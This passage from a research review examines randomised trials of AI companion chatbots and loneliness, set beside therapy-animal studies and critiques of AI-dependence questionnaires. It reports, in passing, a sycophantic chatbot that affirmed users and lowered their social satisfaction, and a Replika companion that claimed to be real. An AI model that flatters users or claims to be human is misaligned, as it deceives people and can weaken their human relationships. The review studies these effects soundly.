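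Researchers who study contact with animals can also use measurements that participants can't easily adjust. WSU's *Study demonstrates stress reduction benefits from petting dogs, cats* describes an experiment with 249 students in which ten minutes of contact with cats and dogs lowered cortisol, a stress hormone. The wider evidence is less consistent. *The effect of pet therapy on the physiological and subjective stress response* (Ein, Li and Vickers, 2018) pooled measurements from before and after pet therapy and found significant changes in heart rate and self-reported anxiety, but not in blood pressure. Loneliness can't be measured with a hormone test, so chatbot studies of loneliness have to rely on what people report.

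### The comparison activity sets the size of the effect

The benefit of 15 minutes with Jessie can look large or nonexistent, depending on the comparison. In the first experiment, the chatbot's advantage was 11.7 points over doing nothing and 3.7 over YouTube, but it did 0.3 points worse than a stranger. Participants doing nothing had to sit alone with their thoughts, without a device, another person or a pet, and became lonelier as a result, which accounts for 4.9 of the 11.7 points.

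Research on therapy animals shows the same pattern. *A meta-analysis of Animal Assisted Interventions targeting pain, anxiety and distress* (Waite, Hamilton and O’Brien, 2018) pooled 22 studies in medical settings. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the effects were significantly smaller when the control group also had human contact. For example, if a visit from a dog and its handler lowers anxiety by 10 points and a visit from the handler alone lowers it by 6, the dog adds 4 points. A study that compares the two visits will measure those 4 points, while one that compares the joint visit with usual care will measure the combined benefit of 10.

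This makes some impressive results hard to interpret. *Controlled clinical trial of canine therapy versus usual care* found 35% lower anxiety among emergency department patients visited by a dog and its handler, but no group met the handler alone. *The effects of animal-assisted therapy on anxiety ratings of hospitalized psychiatric patients* compared a session with an animal to an ordinary recreation session and found that the reductions in anxiety did not differ significantly. *What are the effects of animals on the health and wellbeing of residents in care homes?*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which residents visited by a dog were less lonely than those who had no visits, but a robotic dog worked just as well.

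The right comparison for a chatbot depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Using one may do a good deal for someone who would have sat alone but nothing for someone who would have phoned a sister.

### Relief after a session and loneliness over months

Momentary relief does not necessarily reduce lasting loneliness. Suppose that a chat lowers someone's loneliness by 6 points for an hour, after which the effect wears off. The average reduction over 16 waking hours is about 0.4 points, or just over 0.01 SD. A trial would need around 100,000 people in each group to detect this, by the 16/*d*² rule. The benefit would be much larger if relief lasted all day or grew with each session.

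The week-long study offers some evidence on whether relief lasts until the next day. Chatbot users' loneliness averaged 36.6 before their daily sessions, and the control group's average works out at about 36. People who had talked to the chatbot the day before were therefore about as lonely as people who had never used it. Loneliness fell gradually in both groups, by 0.9 points a day with the chatbot and 1.4 without it. De Freitas and colleagues attribute this decline to the daily check-ins. They did not measure how many hours the relief lasted. In the emergency department trial, anxiety was still reduced nearly two hours after the dog had left.

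Longer studies also suggest that momentary and lasting effects can differ. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which students' mood improved after they talked to a chatbot, but their loneliness did not fall. In the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who kept using it.

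Short-term relief from loneliness could plausibly make people either more or less likely to seek human contact later. Gee and colleagues argue that lonely people often expect others to reject them, and that even a brief pleasant encounter can weaken this expectation and make the next encounter easier. De Freitas and colleagues describe loneliness as a state that motivates people to seek company. If a chatbot removes that motivation, its user may be less likely to call a friend.

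### Is brief relief worth having?

Defenders of AI companions reply that relief has value even if it does not last. De Freitas told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that "even brief, synthetic interactions can provide emotional relief", and he argued in his newspaper article for an open mind about "any tool that helps at all". We do not usually dismiss a painkiller because the headache may come back tomorrow. If a daily chat gave someone an hour of relief, it would add up to 365 hours over a year.

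The argument is most persuasive for people who have nobody to talk to. If a recently widowed man can't sleep at three in the morning and has no friend to call, the relevant comparison is between talking to a chatbot and doing nothing. He also has less human contact to lose.

The participants, though, were ordinary users of websites for paid tasks, not people like him, and their average loneliness was about 35 out of 100. Sasin reports that lonelier people benefited more, but this could be because people who rate their loneliness unusually high tend to give a lower rating next time whatever they do, and those who start near zero have little room to improve. To show that the loneliest people gain most, researchers would have to compare them with equally lonely people who did something else.

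The value of brief relief also depends on whether it replaces time with other people. The widower is better off if he talks to a chatbot at night and still visits his daughter on Sunday, but if he stops visiting her because he no longer feels the need, the hours of relief may leave him lonelier overall. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt each day for a week, but not whom they had seen or called.

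## Randomised trials lasting several weeks

A trial that lasts several weeks can show whether the relief people feel after a conversation builds into a lasting change. At least eight research teams have randomly assigned people to use chatbots for between five days and six weeks. The results seem to conflict. Participants became less lonely in one trial, lonelier in another, and neither in several more. The meaning of each result depends largely on what the comparison group did.

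### Compared with nothing

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested a wellbeing app called Flourish on 486 undergraduates at three US colleges in autumn 2024. The app asks students how they feel, and a chatbot called Sunnie talks with them about it, then suggests an activity, such as a walk in nature or paying someone a compliment. The researchers asked one group to use the app at least two days a week for six weeks. The other group, a waitlist control, had only the support its college already offered.

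Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but faster among students with the app. They also gained more in positive feelings, resilience and a sense of belonging. Mindfulness and a general measure of flourishing held steady with the app and declined without it. The researchers found no effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

The benefits were small. At week six, positive feelings were 0.33 SD higher in the app group, but the groups had probably differed slightly from the start. In the researchers' model, the app raised positive feelings by 0.22 points every two weeks, or 0.66 points over six weeks, which is about 0.2 SD. For loneliness, the published coefficients imply a benefit of roughly 0.15 SD.

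The evidence for each benefit is also weak. Six of the eight main outcomes were statistically significant, but all six p-values lay between 0.02 and 0.05. With eight outcomes, a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.006. That threshold is too strict for outcomes that overlap this much, but the overlap also means that the six results are not independent evidence of benefit.

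Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that, without an active control group, some of the effects could come from feeling supported or from wanting to please the researchers. They point to students' written comments, 58% of which described better wellbeing. But the students who wrote those comments also filled in the questionnaires, and had the same expectations both times. Better evidence against a general wish to please is that depression and anxiety scores did not change, since such a wish would probably have improved them too. However, an app that keeps recommending mindfulness and connection could also teach students to describe themselves in those terms.

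It is also unclear how much the chatbot contributed. Students also got activities, badges, reminders and weekly reports, and only 22% of the comments credited the chatbot. Use was light, at about 5 to 20 minutes a week. The paper reports an average of 3.49 days a week, but its figures for the three fortnights (5.85, 4.58 and 5.46 days) average only about 2.6 days a week. The students reported these numbers themselves, from a log in the app.

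Several researchers have a financial interest in the result. Cachia and Zhao work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board. Julian De Freitas, another author, advises the company and owns shares in it. The colleagues who recruited the students and collected the data declared no conflicts. The team pre-registered its hypotheses and published its data, so other researchers can check the analysis, but not how the app would have done against a more demanding comparison.

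A much larger trial with the same kind of comparison had the opposite result. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a working paper from CESifo, an economic research network. The researchers followed 12,365 French adults for four weeks. They asked half to have personal conversations with an AI chatbot and left the other half to live as usual. The chatbot users enjoyed the conversations, but by the end they were lonelier, less satisfied with life and slightly more depressed than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

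With about 6,200 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect a difference as small as 0.05 SD. The harm could therefore be statistically clear but very small, and Osmonbekov does not give its size. The direction of the effect is harder to dismiss, because the usual bias in a comparison with no intervention should have made the chatbot look better. That bias could run the other way if many participants already believed that chatbots make people lonely.

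The conversations may also have done harm because of their subject, regardless of who or what was replying. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, told Osmonbekov that talking to an AI might "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination" and leave people less inclined to go out. Writing about the same problems in a diary every day might have the same effect. A journaling group would have helped separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of dwelling on personal matters for a month.

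The French result doesn't necessarily contradict the Flourish result. Sunnie encourages students to do things with other people, whereas the French participants spent less time with friends and family. A chatbot that encourages its users to spend time with other people could reduce loneliness even if long personal conversations with a chatbot increase it. But the Flourish benefits may not be real, because they were small and the comparison favoured the app.

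Rodriguez and colleagues cite one of the largest randomised trials of therapy dog visits to young patients, which took place at several outpatient cancer clinics. Some children had weekly visits for four months, while others had only their usual care. The visits did not reduce the children's stress or anxiety, or improve their quality of life.

This null result is more informative than one against an active control, because the children in usual care had no extra visitor. The dog, its handler and the novelty of the visits should therefore all have favoured the treatment group.

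### Compared with another activity

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and their colleagues at the University of British Columbia recruited 296 students in their first term, when many people are separated from family and old friends. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen first-year student, texted a chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day about how the day had gone. The team had pre-registered the study, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

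Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student, and by about 2% both among those who messaged a chatbot called Sam and among those who wrote one sentence in a journal, according to 404 Media. Journaling and messaging Sam were not closely matched, since a sentence takes perhaps a minute and students sent Sam eight to ten messages a day. But the extra time and attention gave the chatbot an advantage, so the mismatch can't explain why Sam did no better than journaling.

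The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Rearranging the 16/*d*² rule gives the smallest effect that a trial with *n* people per group can reliably detect:

*d* ≈ 4 / √*n*

With about 99 people per group, the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect is 0.40 SD. Adjusting for how lonely students were at the start could lower this to about 0.29 SD, if starting and final scores correlate at 0.7. If chatting with Sam really reduced loneliness by 0.2 SD more than journaling did, a trial of this size would have had a 29% chance of detecting the difference without the adjustment, and about a 50% chance with it.

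The students who texted each other also provided less information than their number suggests. Both members of each pair were in the study, so a good or bad match could affect how lonely both felt. If outcomes within pairs correlated at 0.2, 99 students would provide as much information as about 83 unrelated ones.

Critics have also questioned whether the comparison between Sam and the human partners was fair. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting. That meeting may have created some trust, and no student could meet Sam. This is a reasonable objection to describing the partners as strangers. It matters less to a university deciding what to offer new students, because the university could easily arrange both the meeting and the texting.

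De Freitas raised the same objection and added that it was unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Li has since told Hepburn, in an interview for *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, that computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania had given Sam a memory, so it could bring up, for example, a barbecue a student had mentioned three days earlier. Memory may not matter much for loneliness, though. Kirk and colleagues varied whether their chatbot could use earlier conversations, and Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) report in *Tailored to you* that this made no difference to participants' social or emotional health.

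Sam may have been less engaging than a commercial companion. In *The human advantage we're not leveraging*, Freeland Fisher quotes Sam's instructions, which said that it was "not a human peer" and should not press students to confide in it. By contrast, her own Replika "boyfriend" sometimes insisted that he was real and offered to introduce her to his mother. A chatbot like that might create a stronger bond, though the trial gives no reason to think that this would make anyone less lonely. Sam also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that is far less capable than current models.

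Lack of warmth is an unlikely explanation. In about 2,000 of the daily conversations that the researchers analysed, Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but the students expressed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suggests that people feel less lonely when they can also give support, which would be hard to give a chatbot. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not randomise how much support students gave, and people may be kinder to someone they already like.

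A human partner can also become a friend. The researchers left the chat rooms open for a week after the trial, and 33% of students with a human partner kept using them, compared with 14% of those with Sam and 3% of the journaling group. Freeland Fisher also reports that 37% of students with a human partner exchanged contact details. A wish to please the researchers is less likely to explain these figures than to explain questionnaire answers, because nobody had asked the students to continue.

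The result may not apply to people who are more isolated. Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, and they had hundreds of other first-year students nearby. Dunn told UBC that AI companions might still be valuable to people with fewer opportunities, such as some elderly adults. The researchers also stress that they did not find that chatbots make people lonelier. Students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after journaling.

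In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a commercial companion, or playing the New York Times word games. Word games are a good comparison because people also play them alone, by typing, in an app that rewards daily use. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots, which showed that both groups kept to the task on an average of 6.6 days a week.

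The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a questionnaire about belonging and relationships), or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The analysis covered the 155 people who finished, about 77 per group, which was enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.46 SD or larger, or somewhat smaller ones with adjustment for starting scores. A large effect in either direction is unlikely after three weeks, but the trial can't distinguish a small benefit from a small harm or no effect.

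The one difference was that, after one week and again after two, people in the Replika group were more likely to say they wanted company, support or someone to talk to. After one week they averaged 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.46 in the word game group. The chatbot may have encouraged people to seek company, or it may have left them wanting more than it could provide. The difference had disappeared by the end of the third week, and it may have been due to chance, since the trial compared the groups on several measures at several dates.

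Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their relationships, and they suggest that this "may be cause for concern". But the reported effects were mostly good. The correlation between seeing Replika as humanlike and saying that it had helped was between 0.61 and 0.71, depending on the week. Yet people who saw it as humanlike scored no differently from anyone else on the social health questionnaire. Pet owners in the pandemic survey by Clements and colleagues likewise praised their animals but did not have better scores.

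Small trials are common in research on animals too. Rodriguez and colleagues cite a review of animal-assisted psychotherapy for trauma in which seven of the nine trials were too small, and five had fewer than 17 participants.

### Compared with the same companion switched off

Researchers can test a toy or robot both switched on and switched off, which is impossible with a living animal. PARO is a furry robot seal that moves and makes sounds when people stroke it. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (2017), by Wendy Moyle and colleagues, describes a ten-week Australian trial with 415 care home residents who had dementia. Some had regular 15-minute sessions with PARO, some had the same sessions with the seal switched off, and the rest had only their usual care.

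In video recordings, residents with the working robot showed more pleasure and less agitation than those in usual care. But its only clear advantage over the switched-off seal was that residents looked at it and talked to it more. The three groups did not differ on a standard agitation questionnaire. Without the switched-off seal, the researchers might have credited the robot's behaviour with benefits that a soft toy could have provided.

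The researchers randomised 28 care homes. People in the same home share staff and routines, so the 415 residents provide less information than 415 people randomised individually. The trial also studied mood and behaviour in dementia, so it can't show whether a robot or a chatbot reduces loneliness in other people.

### One version of a chatbot compared with another

A chatbot has to respond, so researchers have varied how it responds. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of communicating with three kinds of conversation. Seven of the researchers were at MIT and four worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

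| | Any topic | Set personal topics | Set impersonal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
| Neutral voice | Condition 4 | Condition 5 | Condition 6 |
| Expressive voice | Condition 7 | Condition 8 | Condition 9 |

After the researchers adjusted for how long people used the chatbot, those with a voice version were slightly less lonely than those with text, by 0.04 for the neutral voice and 0.03 for the expressive one. If these figures are points on the 1-to-4 loneliness scale, they amount to about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

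Even this small advantage may come from the adjustment. People given a voice version spent more time with the chatbot, and heavier use went with more loneliness. Adjusting for time removes that part of the difference from the comparison, and it also means that the groups are no longer the ones the researchers created at random. The plain difference between the groups is roughly:

plain difference = adjusted difference + loneliness per extra minute × extra minutes

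People given the expressive voice used the chatbot for 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for those given text. If the published coefficient of 0.03 is the extra loneliness for each daily minute, the difference in loneliness between the two groups, without adjusting for usage, is −0.03 + 0.03 × 1.81, or about +0.02. For the neutral voice, the difference from text is almost zero. Giving people voice instead of text therefore probably made no difference to their loneliness.

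The topic of conversation had a small effect in the other direction. People assigned to personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, scored 0.03 higher on loneliness at the end than those who could talk about anything. This fits the idea that a month of daily personal conversation could have contributed to loneliness in the French trial. But the difference is very small, and Fang and colleagues tested many others.

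People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the study and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. They also scored higher on emotional dependence. This was the most widely reported result, but it did not come from the randomised comparison. Fang and colleagues present it under the heading "Daily AI chatbot usage impacts loneliness and socialization with real people", although their abstract uses the more accurate word "correlated".

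The researchers assigned the version of the chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, and their average use ranged from 1 to almost 28 minutes a day. The link between heavier use and loneliness could therefore reflect reverse causation or confounding, as it could in a survey. Self-selection could also explain why the advantages of voice faded among heavy users.

On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that the trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. The trial also cannot show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it.

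In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 US adults to one of four groups for three weeks. One group discussed personal problems with a sycophantic chatbot, which agreed with users and affirmed their views. Another used a neutral version, a third used a version that challenged them, and the fourth had no chatbot and no task. Participants in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations each.

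People given the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than people given the neutral one (5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 SD), but they did not spend less time with others. They also came closer to treating the chatbot as an alternative to friends and family for advice. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt other people understood them. The chatbot's style did not affect participants' general mood either. Kirk and colleagues similarly found no benefit to wellbeing in their month-long experiment.

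The published results on social satisfaction compare the chatbots only with each other, because the researchers asked about it in weekly surveys and the group without a chatbot completed surveys only at the start and the end. The sycophantic version might have made people less satisfied with their friends, or the neutral version might have made them more satisfied, perhaps by helping them see the other side of a quarrel. Either would be a reason to prefer the neutral chatbot, but only a comparison with people who had no chatbot could show which occurred.

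The researchers also designed the conversations to bring out the risks of flattery, by having participants choose from topics in which they were considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The effect could be smaller when people use a chatbot for ordinary company. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, and 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. A company that relies on users' preferences could end up choosing the version that leaves them less satisfied with other people.

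Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind randomly assigned 992 people to discuss relationships for five days with one of three versions of a chatbot. One version remembered earlier conversations, one had a summary of the person's answers to a questionnaire, and one knew nothing about them. People's sense of closeness to the chatbot changed over the five days, and the researchers attribute this mainly to repeated use, not personalisation. The random assignment supports the conclusion that personalisation was not the main cause. The evidence for repeated use is weaker because everyone used a chatbot, so the study can't show what effect answering the same questions for five days had on its own.

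### People who want a chatbot and people who do not

Most people in these trials had not gone looking for a companion. About 72% of participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues had never used a companion chatbot, and the students in Canada might never have thought of talking to one like Sam. If companions mainly help people who want them, the average benefit across all participants will be smaller than the benefit to those people.

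*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments. Participants recalled an emotional event from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their choice. In the main analysis of 944 people, only those who had chosen AI rated its support as better than a person's.

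Because the experiments assigned partners at random, they show that people who prefer AI rate a conversation with it more highly, but not that having a choice improves the conversation. People who choose AI differ in other ways, such as being more likely to believe that it won't judge them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to randomise whether people get a choice. Disappointment may also have affected the ratings, since someone who asked for a person and got a chatbot might have given it a low rating whatever it wrote.

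These results come from ratings of five-minute conversations, so they can't show whether people who choose a companion become less lonely over several weeks. The paper also includes a 28-day study, in which daily conversations made people more willing to discuss personal matters with AI and less willing to discuss them with other people, but only when the conversations were personal. That study and the trial by Fang and colleagues both had 981 participants, involved OpenAI and used the same three kinds of topic. The participants are almost certainly the same people, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

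### The trials side by side

The table lists the shorter experiments last, because they do not measure lasting loneliness.

| Trial and participants | Control | Length | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourish app, 486 students (Cachia and colleagues) | Waitlist | 6 weeks | Loneliness, mood and other wellbeing | Small benefits, but none for depression, anxiety or stress |
| Personal conversations with a chatbot, 12,365 French adults (Osmonbekov) | Life as usual | 4 weeks | Loneliness, life satisfaction, time with others | Worse on all three |
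| Weekly therapy dog visits, children with cancer (Rodriguez and colleagues) | Usual care | 4 months | Stress, anxiety, quality of life | No benefit |
| Supportive chatbot, 296 students (UBC) | Texting a student, or journaling | 2 weeks | Loneliness | Fell with a human partner; chatbot no better than journaling |
| Replika, 183 adults (Guingrich and Graziano) | Word games | 3 weeks | Loneliness, social health | No significant difference |
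| PARO robot seal, 415 people with dementia (Moyle and colleagues) | Seal switched off, or usual care | 10 weeks | Engagement, mood, agitation | Some benefits over usual care; only more engagement than the switched-off seal |
| ChatGPT in nine conditions, 981 adults (Fang and colleagues) | Other versions and topics | 4 weeks | Loneliness, socialising | Very small differences between versions |
| Sycophantic chatbot, 1,364 adults (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot | 3 weeks | Satisfaction with social life | Lower than with the neutral chatbot |
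| Personalised chatbot, 992 adults (Akbulut and colleagues) | Chatbot without personal information | 5 days | Closeness to the chatbot | Little effect of personalisation |
| Support from AI, 944 adults (Shi and colleagues) | Support from a person | 5 minutes | Rated quality of support | AI better only among people who had chosen it |

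## Evidence on dependence, including what happens when access stops

Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT scored higher on emotional dependence, but such a score can mix up dependence with heavy use and attachment. Someone who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening is a heavy user, and if she would miss it, she is also attached to it. She is dependent on it only if she struggles to control her use and that use harms or displaces other parts of her life, for example if she keeps resolving to go to bed earlier but stays up talking to it.

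*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who spent about two hours a day role-playing with five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on the same idol. His use was a problem because his sleep and work suffered, not because of the time it took, since many people watch television for longer. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers with two sisterly characters, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. He changed his habits within days, so he may not have lost control of them, and even this case fits only part of the definition.

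### Grief for a pet is not addiction

Missing a companion is a sign of attachment. De Freitas lists four marks of attachment: people try to stay close to what they are attached to, suffer when separated from it, turn to it for comfort, and feel secure enough because of it to go out and do other things. An owner's attachment to a dog can show all four. When the dog dies, she may cry for weeks and keep the lead by the door, but nobody concludes from this that the dog was bad for her.

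In a survey that De Freitas summarises, Replika users said they would mourn their AI companion more than a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car, but less than a beloved pet. They did not expect losing it to disappoint them noticeably more than losing the other things. These were predictions, though, and people may predict such feelings badly. Mokos and colleagues surveyed people before and after they lost a pet and found no significant change in wellbeing.

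Grief over losing a companion is still a harm, and people who never had one avoid it. But we would expect a strong reaction to the loss whether the companion had been good or bad for its owner.

Researchers use "dependence" inconsistently. Vasiliu applies it to frequent use and a felt need for a chatbot, even without loss of control or clear impairment, and reserves "addiction" for more severe cases. The two main psychiatric diagnostic manuals recognise gambling disorder but not a disorder of chatbot use. In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) argue that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning. They found no such evidence in the research on ChatGPT.

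Accounts of people having problems with their chatbot use have accumulated since early 2025. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) draws on discussions in 14 Reddit forums and sorts the problems into escapist role-play, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes". Such accounts show that some people struggle to stop, but they can't be used to estimate how many, because people who use chatbots without difficulty have little reason to post about it.

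### Questionnaires that count a benefit as a symptom

To estimate how common dependence is, researchers rely on questionnaires. Vasiliu describes at least seven, and several others exist. The table gives a selection.

| Questionnaire | Questions | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational AI Dependence Scale | 20 | Loss of control, withdrawal, changes in mood, negative effects |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11 | Preoccupation, loss of control, impaired functioning |
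| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale | 8 | Excessive trust, compulsive use, difficulty functioning without a chatbot |
| Problematic Use of Conversational AI scale | 6 | Preoccupation, loss of control, escape, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict |
| AI dependence scale adapted from one for smartphones | 5 | Includes failed attempts to cut down and anxiety without AI |

The individual questions vary in quality. *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* gives one from the five-item scale, about having tried and failed to spend less time on AI, which directly concerns control. The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale includes a question about whether people would feel anxious or uncomfortable without chatbots. A yes to that is weaker evidence of dependence, because most people who wear glasses could say the same about their glasses.

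A scale that measures "relationship dependency" has a more serious flaw. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) lists among its items "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone" and another about the AI making socialising more engaging and interesting. A companion that did what its makers promise would therefore raise its users' dependency scores, and a trial that used this scale could report a benefit as a harm. The loneliness item fits the rest of the scale better (a coefficient of 0.64) than the item about treating the AI as a genuine companion (0.56).

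The problem extends to measures of use. Zhang and colleagues used a seven-item scale to measure how intensely people used Character.AI. One item is "I would be sorry if character chatbots were no longer available," and people who agree with it may spend very little time with the chatbots.

Most validation work has tested whether a questionnaire is consistent, which is much easier to show than whether it measures dependence. *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students* (2026) reports values of Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of consistency, between 0.87 and 0.92 for widely used scales. These are high, but alpha depends on the number of questions as well as on how well they agree:

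α = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of questions and *r* is the average correlation between them. With a modest average correlation of 0.3, alpha is 0.90 for 20 questions and 0.68 for five. A high alpha shows that the questions measure something in common, but not what it is. Twenty questions about enthusiasm for gadgets could also reach 0.90. According to the same review, the scales measure overlapping but different things, and researchers still need to test how well scores predict later outcomes.

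*Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) lists further faults in earlier scales. Their developers often recruited too few people and did not test the finished questionnaire on a new sample. They also did not check measurement invariance, which is whether a question works the same way for different groups, such as men and women. Without it, a difference in scores between two groups may only reflect how they read the questions. Newer work is sometimes better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, developed their 20 questions with one sample of Chinese students and tested them on another. Alkan, Boduroğlu and Yıgıter (2026), in *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale*, examined invariance among 640 people in Turkey.

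Neither step answers Vasiliu's most basic objection, that the reasoning can be circular. Researchers take the criteria for an existing addiction, replace the word "smartphone" or "gaming" with "AI", and treat high scores as evidence that AI is addictive. A better test would be whether high scorers really fail when they try to stop, or whether a clinician who did not know their scores would judge them impaired.

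The studies that use these scales are also narrow. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, 20 of which had recruited college or university students. Nearly all were surveys, most of them taken at a single point in time. Eight studies did not explicitly define what they were studying. Ten used questionnaires written by their own researchers, who statistically checked only three of them.

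Published rates of dependence are hard to interpret because they depend on the cut-off researchers choose. Vasiliu cites a study in which 17% of Chinese adolescents were dependent on AI at first and 24% a semester later, and another in which 33% of 248 students in Zimbabwe showed addictive patterns. In the second study, 66% of students had tried and failed to cut down, twice as many as the researchers classed as addicted, so a different cut-off could have doubled the rate. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* states that the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has no clinical cut-off.

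The Chinese study gives better evidence of whether distress or dependence comes first. Adolescents with more anxiety and depression later became more dependent on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This suggests that distress leads some young people to rely on AI, and gives reason to doubt survey-based claims that dependence causes distress.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, which is the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler, for example, may feel driven to keep playing even though he enjoys it less than he used to.

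Kirk and colleagues tested whether a warm chatbot could produce this pattern. Their main experiment began with 2,028 UK adults, who were meant to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks in spring 2025. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 1,820 (91%) reached the final session. Another 1,506 people had a single session, and about 87% answered a survey about a month later.

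The researchers controlled the chatbot's warmth by changing the model itself instead of giving it written instructions. A language model represents a conversation internally as long lists of numbers. Using about 16,000 pairs of warm and cold replies, they found a pattern, called a steering vector, that made the replies warmer when added to those numbers and colder when subtracted:

steered numbers = ordinary numbers + λ × steering vector

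The study varied the chatbot's warmth using five settings of λ, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the model's normal manner) to +1 (warm). At the warm end, the chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed a friend's interest in the user. In tests, a request such as "act more like a tool" could override a manner set by written instruction but barely affected the steered model, so participants could not easily talk a chatbot out of its assigned manner. A separate test with 297 people confirmed that they noticed the differences in warmth between settings.

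Kirk and colleagues also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Their main comparison was between the two warm settings and the two cold ones.

| Outcome | Warm chatbots minus cold chatbots |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0 to 100) | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was (0 to 100) | +0.2, not significant |
| Feeling understood by it (0 to 100) | +10.3 |
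| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0 to 100) | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future (0 to 100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

In the first session, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Only about half of this change came from people tiring of warmth, and their liking for the warm chatbots declined only slightly. Over the 19 sessions after the first, ratings of the warm chatbots fell by about 3 points (0.17 per session), while ratings of the cold ones rose by about 4 (0.19 per session).

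Wanting, by contrast, increased. Every Friday participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", a measure of what the researchers call separation distress. Ratings rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with warmer chatbots. The 6 points in the table are the average difference between warm and cold chatbots, not the rise over the month.

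Much of the rise came in the last week, when the conversations were ending for good. Sadness also increased among people with cold chatbots, including those who spent the month debating policy. Some participants may have been sorry that the study was over, since 93% said they had enjoyed it and it paid £12 an hour. That cannot explain the difference between the warm and cold groups, because both were in the same study for the same pay.

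The researchers also tried to measure attachment through behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money, but 44% did it. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as in the single-session study, which implies a rate of about 28% there. This looks like attachment growing over the month, but many participants may just have been polite. People with the coldest chatbot also said goodbye often, so the warm and cold groups did not differ significantly on average.

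### Does this pattern amount to dependence?

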